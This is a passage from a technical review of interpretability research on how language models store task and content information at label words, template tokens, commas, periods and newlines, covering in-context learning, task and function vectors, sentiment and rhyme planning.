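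The number of demonstrations also matters. With arbitrary labels, Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao traced the improvement to a signal that some label has appeared twice. Without this signal, the heads that would otherwise attend to the label words put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which acts as an attention sink. In one such head, the first token's attention weight was 0.91, and adding the signal by hand lowered it to 0.37. Most of the 2023 experiments used one demonstration per class, the condition in which Qwen3-4B mostly doesn't attend to the label words. However, those experiments used meaningful labels, and Wang and colleagues got similar results with two demonstrations per class.

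### When every label is wrong

If the target position copies its answer from the label words in the demonstrations, the model should fail when none of them is correct. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) sees a serious problem for copying accounts here, because they cannot explain a correct answer that never appeared in the demonstrations. The predicted failure does occur in at least one setting. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, which was the opposite of the correct label for the test item. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. With a mixture of nonsense labels, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on the correct word, "dog".

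Liu accepts that the label-word account predicts this pull toward the demonstrated labels, but argues that it misses a later step in which the model overwrites a correct answer it has already computed. Decoding the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B as if they were the last one gave the correct answer nearly 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but 0% by layer 14. This result is not conclusive, because Liu's accuracy measure covers only test items whose answer is "dog", and a general lean toward "dog" in layers 9 to 11 would produce the same accuracy there. Patching gives firmer evidence that attention in the later layers drives the failure. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention activations in three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels recovered 98.4% of the lost probability.

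### Choosing among examples or pooling them

Researchers still disagree about how the target position uses several label words at once. According to Cho and colleagues, and to Gao and Gao, the target attends most to the label words whose demonstrations resemble the new question. Bakalova and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. When they replaced the keys or queries with those from other valid prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed on any of their five tasks.

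Differences between the tasks probably account for most of the disagreement. To classify a review, the model has to choose between "Positive" and "Negative", and the examples that resemble the review indicate which label fits. Choosing between the examples' answers, such as "Beijing" and "Tokyo", doesn't help the model name the capital of Germany. Every example illustrates the same rule and none contains the answer, so the target can combine information from all of them.

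Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured this pooling, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. They approximated the summed output of the heads that carry the task to the final position as a weighted sum of the outputs each example produced alone. The approximation and the actual output had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. The weights depended mostly on position, and later examples had larger weights. When some examples were ambiguous, attention moved toward the clear ones, and swapping the examples' keys removed this shift. So keys can affect pooling too, by marking which examples are informative.

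Some attention heads may recognize the set of possible labels while others choose among them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), the heads that recognize the label set attend to the demonstrations' labels, and those that pick the right label attend mainly to the text of the new question. The heads that recognize the label set overlapped more across datasets.

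The search and the pooling both fit the sequence proposed in the 2023 work, in which the model collects information at the examples and later retrieves it for use at the final position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the label-word account and Bakalova and colleagues' circuit as the same division of labor. The evidence only partly supports the stronger claim that label words hold a summary sufficient for the prediction. The best evidence comes from two-class prompts with short sentences and repeated labels, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In those prompts, the summary can consist of just one class and one label.

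## Template words, colons and newlines in few-shot prompts

When Wang and colleagues compressed demonstrations to their label words, the model stopped answering with labels, so they had to keep the template's representations as well. Template tokens such as "Answer", the colon after it and the newline may only mark where a label belongs, or may also hold information about the demonstrations. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by sorting a prompt's tokens into classes and removing each class in turn.

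### Hiding one class of token at a time

Each prompt had an instruction, four demonstrations and a test question. For AGNews, the instruction was "Classify the news articles into the categories of World, Sports, Business, and Technology." Bai and colleagues sorted the demonstrations' tokens as follows:

- Template tokens are the fixed frame, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the newlines.
- Stopwords are punctuation marks and common words, but only those that also occur in the instruction. For AGNews they were "the", "into", "of", "and", the comma, the period and the newline.
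- Content tokens are everything else in the input text.

Label words belong to none of these classes, and the test question could attend to them in all the main experiments.

A class is "performance-critical" if it meets two conditions. Let H_P be the representations of all the tokens before the test question, H* those of one class, and Acc(H) the model's accuracy when the test question can attend only to H. Then

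Acc(H*) ≫ Acc(∅)

Acc(H_P) ≫ Acc(H_P − H*)

The first condition is a kind of sufficiency, and the second is a kind of necessity. The sign ≫ means "noticeably higher", with no fixed threshold.

To measure these accuracies, Bai and colleagues ran the whole prompt through the model but masked the chosen representations from the test question. The demonstrations' own attention stayed intact, so a colon could still collect information from an article that the test question could not see. They used SST-2, TREC and AGNews, along with DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia article) and two datasets, RTE and CB, that ask whether one statement follows from another. Llama 2 7B had these average accuracies:

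| Demonstration tokens visible to the test question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 70.7 |
| All except stopwords | 68.2 |
| All except content | 66.9 |
| All except template | 37.9 |
| Template and label words only | 67.3 |
| Stopwords and label words only | 59.4 |
| Content and label words only | 37.9 |
| None (no demonstrations) | 36.0 |

Hiding the template lowered performance by 32.8 points, compared with 3.8 for the content and 2.5 for the stopwords. Stopwords help a good deal on their own, but hiding them makes little difference when the template is present.

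Template tokens helped more than stopwords or content tokens even when the number of tokens was equal. With the Llama tokenizer, the four demonstrations contained about 221 content tokens on average, 53 template tokens and 45 stopwords. When Bai and colleagues let Mistral 7B attend to only the label words and ten tokens of one class, it scored 76.3% with template tokens, 70.8% with stopwords and 58.0% with content tokens.

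The average hides large differences between datasets. Without the template, Llama 2 7B fell from 85.0% to 0.9% on AGNews but only from 55.0% to 53.6% on CB. Guessing among the four AGNews labels would give 25%, and the model scored 50.2% with no demonstrations. The 0.9% score therefore suggests that the model had mostly stopped producing labels, perhaps because nothing separated the article text from the label words. Some of the 32.8 points must reflect this kind of confusion rather than the loss of stored information about the task.

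### Newlines as a backup

The newline counts as both a template token and a stopword, and the main experiments masked it whenever they masked either class. Bai and colleagues also repeated the test with the newlines left visible, which changes the result considerably. (A caption describes the newlines as masked here too, but the accompanying text and the much higher scores indicate otherwise.)

| Model | Points lost without template or newlines | Points lost without template, newlines visible |
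|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 37.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama 33B | 32.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.5 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 3.8 |

Most of the apparent dependence on words like "Answer" disappears if the test question can still attend to the newlines. But Llama 2 7B also lost only 2.5 points when the stopwords and newlines were hidden and the rest of the template stayed visible, so this doesn't show that the newlines matter more than the words. The model performs well when either set is hidden but not when both are, as would be expected if they held overlapping information. The newline after a label is well placed to hold this information because it comes at the end of the demonstration.

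The 2026 conference version of the paper includes results for a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, on three of the datasets. Gemma scored 81.4% without the template, only about four points below its 85.6% without the content. The results include no score for the full prompt, so the exact loss from hiding the template is unknown. Stopwords could almost replace the template, as Gemma scored 80.4% with only stopwords and label words. Content still could not, as the score with only content and label words was 18.0%.

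### Do the label words do the work?

The label words stayed visible in these experiments, so the results cannot show that the template is enough without them. Bai and colleagues also tested hiding the labels. With only the template visible, Llama 33B's average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.8%, though the drop varied widely across datasets. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 71.8% on RTE and from 75.2% to 31.0% on DBPedia.

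On SST-2, accuracy with the label words hidden was 17.3% when the colons were visible and 88.9% when they were not. If the colons only held useful information, showing them should not lower accuracy that much. Perhaps the visible colons led the model to predict something other than a label, though the experiment does not establish this. With the label words visible, the colons usually helped. In Llama 7B on AGNews, hiding the colons lowered template-only accuracy from 70.8% to 57.3%.

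Bai and colleagues conclude that template tokens, like label words, can be anchors. Their results support this for some datasets, but also show that template tokens and label words each work poorly without the other. On DBPedia, Llama 7B scored 66.2% with both and 0.2% with the template alone.

### Hiding the content or deleting it

The masking results show which tokens the test question gets information from, but not where those tokens got it. A template token might help only because of its own meaning and position. To test this, Bai and colleagues deleted the content tokens from the prompt and compared the results with those from masking.

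In both cases, the test question cannot attend to the content. With masking, though, the template tokens and stopwords can still collect information from the content beforehand, which deletion prevents.

| Model | Content masked (%) | Content deleted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 57.1 | 44.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 7B | 72.8 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama 13B | 70.6 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 33B | 80.1 | 70.4 | 9.7 |

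This is good evidence that content flows into the tokens around it, and it fits the finding by Cho and colleagues that the token before a label encodes the text it follows. The size of the flow is less certain, because deletion leaves demonstrations made of fragments such as "the , of .", which could themselves lower accuracy. In Llama 33B, more than half of the total difference comes from CB, where accuracy was 82.0% with the content masked and 49.0% with it deleted. On TREC, deletion did slightly better than masking.

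The label words also remained visible, so some of the content may have reached the test question through them. The comparison therefore shows that the remaining tokens collected the content, but not how much the template, the punctuation and the labels each contributed.

When Bai and colleagues deleted the template from both the demonstrations and the test question, every model's accuracy fell to 0% on every dataset. The prompt no longer ended in a cue such as "Answer:", and restoring the last prompt token brought accuracy back to its original level. When they deleted the template only from the demonstrations, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 63.0% for Llama 33B and from 74.8% to 29.0% for Llama 7B.

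### Random strings in place of "Answer"

Bai and colleagues next considered three properties that might make a template token useful: its meaning, its repetition across demonstrations, and its role in separating the input from the label.

They first swapped the words, so that "Answer:" came before the article and "Article:" before the label. They then replaced the words with random strings, such as "dsafjkldafdsajk:" and "reqwiorewsdafjl:", and used the same pair in each demonstration and the test question. Finally, they used a different random pair each time. All versions kept the colons and newlines. Average accuracies were as follows:

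| Model | Normal (%) | Swapped (%) | Same random strings (%) | Different random strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 64.2 |

With the same random strings throughout, the smallest model lost 5.4 points, Llama 7B lost 59.3 and Llama 33B lost 13.4. The table doesn't really support a trend with model size, although Bai and colleagues read the results as showing that larger models depend more on the words' meaning.

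Llama 7B's collapse is also weak evidence about storage. The model scored 11.4% on SST-2, which has two labels, so it must usually have produced something that was not a label. A random string before the final colon does not indicate that a label should follow, and Llama 7B apparently could not infer this from four demonstrations, although Llama 33B mostly could.

Repetition matters even when the template words are real words. In another test, Bai and colleagues used words unrelated to the task, such as "dog:" before the article and "cat:" before the label. Llama 2 7B averaged 71.5% on three datasets when every demonstration used "dog" and "cat", but only 33.5% when the pair changed each time, to "juice" and "wine" and then to "sleep" and "wake". Repeating "article" and "answer" gave 69.8%. Varying sensible pairs, such as "input" and "output" or "text" and "label", gave 38.9%, far below the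 score for repeating "dog" and "cat".

One plausible reason is that the model can match a repeated cue at the end of the prompt to earlier uses of the same cue before a label, whereas the changing frames ended in a word that had not yet preceded a label. If so, repetition may help the model find information in the demonstrations rather than help the template tokens store it. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which of these happens.

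Structure was the hardest property to isolate. Bai and colleagues used random strings to frame the demonstration, which removed meaning, and used only one demonstration, which removed repetition. They also hid the demonstration's content. Llama 33B scored 54.5% when the test question could attend to the strings, colons and label, and 44.8% when it could attend only to the colons and label, so even a meaningless string used once seems to hold useful information. The exact averages are doubtful, though, because the reported scores for SST-2 and RTE are identical throughout this test, which looks like a copying error.

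### A task stored at the last arrow or colon

The template token that ends the prompt is also the target position. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that this token's representation partway through the model is a compact record of the task.

Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". Let S be the demonstrations and x the question. The hypothesis is that the model T works in two steps:

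T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

The early layers (A) turn the demonstrations into a task vector θ at the last arrow, and the later layers (f) apply it to the question without going back to the demonstrations. Testing this requires some care, since the arrow can also attend to the question and might already hold its answer. Hendel and colleagues therefore did the following:

1. They ran the demonstrations with a dummy question, such as "Plum →".
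2. They saved the arrow's representation at layer L.
3. They ran the real question with no demonstrations, as "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's representation at layer L with the saved one.

The patch kept about 80 to 90% of the full prompt's accuracy across 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities. Without the patch or demonstrations, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The seven models had between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters, and the patch worked best at a layer in the middle of the model.

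This shows that the vector is nearly sufficient, but a model might still ignore it when the prompt contains demonstrations. To check, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector for another. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With demonstrations of taking a list's last item and a vector for taking the first, it followed the vector 78% of the time.

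Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar vector by tracing the attention heads that supply it. Their default prompts used "Q:" and "A:", so the final token was the colon after "A". They averaged each head's output there over many prompts for a task and patched this average, ā, into prompts with shuffled answers. A head's effect was the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y:

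effect = P(y | shuffled prompt, with ā) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

They ranked the heads by their average effect across tasks. The function vector is the sum of ā over the top heads (10 of 448 in GPT-J). Adding it at the final colon of a prompt with no demonstrations raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer with ten demonstrations.

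The function vector does more than make certain words more likely. The same vector can make the model produce "small" from "big" and "big" from "small". Adding a fixed vector to the vectors for these words couldn't do both, because adding it twice would have to return the original word's vector, which is possible only if the fixed vector is zero. The function vector also has almost no effect when added in late layers, which suggests that when it is added earlier, the layers that follow use it to compute the answer.

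The important heads attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. The final colon therefore appears to get much of its task information from the label words, rather than being a separate source.

It is also unclear whether punctuation is especially suited to holding a task. Hendel and colleagues point out that the token receiving their patch could be anything, since the patch overwrites it. Researchers have also found task vectors at other symbols, including the equals sign in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024). When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to ordinary sentences, GPT-J's accuracy after 'The word "x", means' rose from 1.5% to 55.2%. The final position seems to matter more than the token there, but these studies always extracted the vector at a delimiter, so they do not test whether a word in that position would collect the task information equally well.

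### How much of the format the vector carries

If the vector held only the task, it should work equally well in any format. Todd and colleagues took vectors from prompts that used "Q:" and "A:" and tested them in 20 other templates, with cues such as "input:" and "output:", arrows and vertical bars. With no demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 40.0%, compared with 6.2% without the vector and 57.5% in the original template. They call the vectors robust, which is fair for the average, but results varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

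Larger format changes cause more trouble. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts were open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The earlier *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reported that function vectors from open-ended prompts in two languages grouped by relation, while those from multiple-choice prompts grouped together regardless of relation.

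The format also shows up in what the vectors make a model predict. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". They then added an antonym vector:

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", by 56 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French word, by 31 points |
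| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, by 53 points |

The multiple-choice vector encoded how an answer begins in that format, and it promoted the bracket instead of the antonym. This suggests one way formatting could affect accuracy, since the representation that drives the answer combines the task with its layout. But the experiment changed the whole format, so it does not show that replacing one colon or newline would have a similar effect.

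These models also contain a more abstract representation of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues searched for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in different formats, and summed their outputs into "concept vectors". For "salty", these vectors promoted "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. They generally had smaller effects than function vectors in the matching format but were more consistent across formats. The two methods had at most four of their top 20 heads in common. Patching heads from one format to another still identified the function-vector heads as the ones that drive the answer, so the model represents the relation independently of format but mostly relies on other heads to produce the answer.

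Replacing demonstrations with an instruction also changes the function vector. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and found that they came from only partly overlapping sets of attention heads. Using both vectors together brought additional benefits, which suggests that they don't hold exactly the same information.

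A single vector can also hold only a limited amount of information about a task. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and Bai and colleagues cite later work by Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) that found complex tasks often need several vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it, which may explain the limit. This resembles the weighted sums that Wang, Wang and colleagues measured in Gemma-2 2B. Such a combination acts like one blended demonstration, which may be enough to identify "give the antonym" but not a task whose answers depend on many independent features of the input.

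## Commas, periods and newlines that store content for later use

Few-shot prompts repeat the same frame around every example, so the model can learn which positions to attend to. Ordinary prose has no such frame, and its commas and periods can follow any content. Tigges and colleagues tested whether this punctuation also stores content, using sentiment as the test case. They studied GPT-2 small and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, all small and old by current standards.

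### A direction for sentiment

They first needed a way to measure sentiment in a representation. They wrote prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" and collected the representations at the adjectives. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from another:

d = mean(h at positive adjectives) − mean(h at negative adjectives)

A representation's projection onto d measures how positive or negative it is. The five methods gave similar directions in GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction. The main results come from distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to search for the direction that changes the model's output most when patched.

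Patching can then replace the sentiment and leave the rest of the representation alone. With d scaled to length 1, and h* taken from a text with the opposite sentiment:

h′ = h − (h · d) d + (h* · d) d

On 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews, making this swap in a single layer of Pythia-1.4b reversed the prediction 53.5% of the time with the learned direction. The simpler directions reversed it 12 to 17% of the time, and a random direction did so 0.6% of the time. The learned direction came from the artificial prompts and was not fitted to the reviews.

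The first summary token found in GPT-2 small was a noun, the second "movie" in the prompt. Two attention heads copy sentiment to it from the adjective "incredible" and the verb "enjoyed", and two later heads read it there when the model predicts the next word. Cutting the first two heads out of this route changed the result by only 7% and 4%, because other heads at the final token attend to the adjective and verb directly.

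### The comma after "John hates parties"

A harder task led to much heavier use of punctuation. Each story begins with a sentence such as "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible". Mary has the opposite preference, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model has to favor "nervous" over "excited". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this. Tigges and colleagues scored it by the logit difference, which is the model's raw, pre-softmax score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one.

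The heads that mattered at the second "John" and at "feels" attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties", even after weighting attention by the length of the value vectors. Heads at the final token then attended to "John" and "feels". The preference therefore passes through at least two intermediate stages, first the comma and then these two words.

To measure how much the commas contributed, Tigges and colleagues patched in value vectors from a story in which John loves parties. They froze the attention weights at their original values, so every head attended to the same tokens in the same proportions but received different content. An ordinary patch could also have changed how much attention the commas got, and later heads might have attended to the word "hates" instead, which would have mixed the two effects.

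| Patched values | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma, with the commas kept at their original values | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas had as much effect as the words they followed. Some of the remaining logit difference may come from "and avoids them", which is outside the patched phrase and also indicates John's preference.

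However, freezing the attention weights excludes any influence the comma has through its key. Keys can matter a great deal; Gao and Gao found that a label word's key encodes the class of the sentence before it. Freezing also prevents the model from compensating, so the 37% measures what the commas supply under the original attention pattern, which may be more or less than the model would lose if it could adjust.

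Some heads responded mainly to patches at the commas and others mainly to patches at the words. This model may therefore read summaries through a partly separate mechanism, not just as a side effect of attending to anything that carries sentiment.

### More filler, more reliance on the period

Tigges and colleagues then ended each preference with a period and inserted irrelevant text after it, such as "He has a red hat and wears it everywhere". They again patched the values at the periods and at the phrases separately, and divided the first effect by the second:

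| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of periods ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no filler, the words mattered more than three times as much as the period, but after 22 tokens of filler, the period mattered 15% more than the words. If this trend continues over longer stretches, a model could keep the period's cache entry and drop the entries for the sentence before it. Several methods of compressing the cache are based on this idea.

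Four points from one model on one kind of story are weak evidence for that extrapolation. The reported ratios could rise because the model relies more on the period, or because direct attention to "hates" fades and lowers the denominator while the period carries the same information at every distance.

### Commas in real reviews

Artificial stories put the comma exactly where a summary would be useful. To test natural text, Tigges and colleagues used one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment direction, either at every token or only at the commas.

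| Ablation | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 71% | 38 points |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Mean ablation, commas only | 17% | 19 points |
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1% | under 1 point |

They concluded that nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction passes through the commas. This is true for accuracy, where the commas account for 18 of the 38 points (47%), but for logit difference they account for 18 of 71, or about a quarter.

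The lower figure is probably the better estimate. With two labels, random guessing gets about half the reviews right, so removing sentiment everywhere can lower accuracy by only around 50 points, however badly it damages the representations. Removing it only at the commas lowers accuracy by much less than this limit. Accuracy therefore understates the effect of removing sentiment everywhere and overstates the commas' share of it. The logit difference has no such limit, although a few very confident predictions can dominate its average.

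A quarter is still a lot for tokens with no sentiment of their own, especially since the reviews weren't written to put commas at the ends of opinions. Mean ablation leaves intact any fixed role the commas have as attention sinks, but accuracy fell anyway, so the model was using something that varied from review to review. Removing a single direction reduced accuracy about as much as averaging the whole representation, so most of what the model used at the commas for this task was probably sentiment.

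None of these ablations removed sentiment from an equal number of ordinary words. Without that control, the results show that commas carry sentiment, but not that they carry more than nearby words such as nouns. Other models may depend on punctuation much less than Pythia-2.8b does.

### A rhyming word at the newline

The commas in these experiments hold information about earlier words, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), a newline seems to hold information about a word that has not yet appeared. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, as it completed rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

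The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognizable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Important features were active at the newline before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later made the model more likely to write "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

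Tracing through an imitation only suggests a mechanism, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the real model:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosted a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.
- They suppressed "rabbit" alone. The model then prepared for the other candidate, and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The change began well before the last word, since "like a" leads naturally to "starving rabbit" but not to "powerful habit".
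- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

Suppression is the most informative, because it removes something the model had computed for itself. Injection shows that later tokens can use a word placed at the newline, which is weaker evidence about what normally happens there. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may encode the animal more than the exact word.

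Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their replacement model lacked the right features for the other poems, or the language model sometimes doesn't plan. They report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show how the rhyme gets from "it" at the end of the line to the newline that follows.

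### Few other models use the newline

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, objected that this evidence came from a few persuasive examples in a closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce. They tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", they averaged the representations at the end of 85 first lines. They then took the difference between two families' averages and multiplied it by 1.5 to get a steering vector. They added this vector at a single token and counted how often the second line switched to the new family.

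Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, which is not very surprising because it is close to replacing the rhyme word. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it was somewhat weaker than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some of the rhyme information goes from the last word to the second line without passing through the newline.

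Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached nearly the same result with activation patching. They swapped representations between pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If the patch succeeded, a line that should have rhymed with "fright" ended in a word like "appear". The table shows how often this happened across five pairs of prompts when they patched every layer at once.

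| Model | Patch at last word (%) | Patch at newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In the other ten models Ma and Rui tested, the effect of patching at the newline never exceeded 7%. Yet in many of them, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the newline. In the largest model of each family, it did clearly better there than at the first token of the second line. From the probe alone, one would have concluded that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also plan at the newline. Ma and Rui suggest instead that the newline attends to the rhyme word and picks up information about its sound, but that later computation doesn't use it.

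In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline partway through the model. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that the last word drives the rhyme in the early layers. Its influence drops sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the newline's influence rises and peaks at 63% at layer 33. This estimate is rough, since individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%, but steering vectors showed the same pattern.

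Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme gets to the newline, which the Claude study left open. Three heads at the newline put at least 95% of their attention on the last word. Patching any single head did nothing, and patching the top three did almost nothing, but patching the top five shifted the rhyme in 46% of cases. To isolate the route more strictly, they changed only the last word's representation, recorded the five heads' resulting output at the newline, and inserted that output into an otherwise untouched run. This shifted the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% as often as replacing the newline's whole representation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

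Differences in tokenization don't explain why only some models store the rhyme at the newline. The Qwen and Llama tokenizers encode a comma followed by a newline as one token, while Gemma's encodes them as two. In Gemma-3-27B the comma had almost no effect, so the content is at the newline. But the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text the same way and don't use the newline. Maar and colleagues' example lines end without a comma, yet the newline still had a pronounced effect only in the two Gemma models. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since Gemma2 9B stores the rhyme at the newline and Llama-3.1-70B does not.

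A model can rhyme without much apparent planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and found that the larger ones rhymed more than half the time, with little sign that they had planned the rhymes.

### A summary or a plan

In a causal model, every representation depends only on earlier text, so the model computes a plan at a newline from the past, just as it does a summary. A summary at a comma can hold a fact about the story, such as "John dislikes parties", whether or not a later question requires it. A plan such as "rabbit" is instead a guess about a later word, and it affects the words before it. Maar and colleagues divide planning into forward planning, which creates a representation of the later word, and backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words that lead there.

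A test of the second part removes the first line of a couplet and the final word of the generated second line, then has the model finish what is left. For example, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", with "trick" removed. If it still tends to choose a word in "-ick", the earlier words must have been leading toward that rhyme. All the models did this more often than chance, and lines produced under steering led toward the new rhyme almost as strongly as normal lines led toward the old one. So the rhyme shapes the middle of the line, even in models that store it at the last word and make little use of the newline.

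In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads retrieve much of this stored information. They attend from every token of the second line to the last word of the first line and the newline after it, but they affect the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end. In four examples, patching just these two heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect of steering.

The newline in Gemma could store only the sound of the first line's last word, leaving the model to choose a rhyming word later. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, and they reproduced most of the newline's effect by changing only what the five heads took from that last word. The newline would then hold a summary of earlier text that limits what the model can write next. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better candidate for planning specific words, because "grab it" settles the sound but not the choice between "rabbit" and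 "habit", and the newline had features for both words. Even there, the newline seems to hold several candidates rather than one chosen word. Its representation is fixed before the second line begins, so it is the same for every second line the model samples from that prompt, whichever word the line ends with.

Maar and colleagues found similar behavior at the end of questions. In all 23 models, steering at that position toward an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also changed the article before the answer from "an" to "a". But when a question strongly suggests "eye", that answer is both the gist of the question and the upcoming noun, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model stored the gist or the noun.

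## Deleting or erasing punctuation across different models

Pythia-2.8b stores sentiment at commas. Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme at a newline, but most models make little use of the newline for rhyming. Two studies tested punctuation more generally. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the earlier text they could reconstruct from each kind of token, then deleted punctuation and common words from test questions. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, left the text intact and erased the representations of periods and question marks inside three models.

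### Reconstructing earlier text from one token

Razzhigaev and colleagues score a token by how well a trained network can recover the text before it:

1. They run a passage through the model and save the token's representation at every layer.
2. A trainable linear layer pools these representations into one vector, and a small MLP turns that vector into an embedding eᵢ.
3. A trainable copy of the original model takes eᵢ as its input and tries to reproduce the preceding words, w₁ to wᵢ₋₁.

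The score is the copy's loss:

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

A lower score means the token's representations hold more recoverable information about the earlier text. On random Wikipedia passages, determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest scores and nouns had the highest in OPT, Phi and Llama models of several sizes.

The result for punctuation fits the idea that closing tokens collect information, but the result for determiners does not, since "the" opens a phrase. The earlier text may be easier to recover from "the" because the model has to predict the noun that follows, and the right noun depends heavily on that text. It may be harder to recover from a noun because the noun's representation also has to hold a specific meaning.

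Pooling the layers hides which layers hold the information. The copy is also a language model that can fill in plausible text from a few clues, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may depend on how they built and trained the decoder. The larger problem is that a model may not use the information a decoder can recover, as with the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B.

### Deleting tokens from the text

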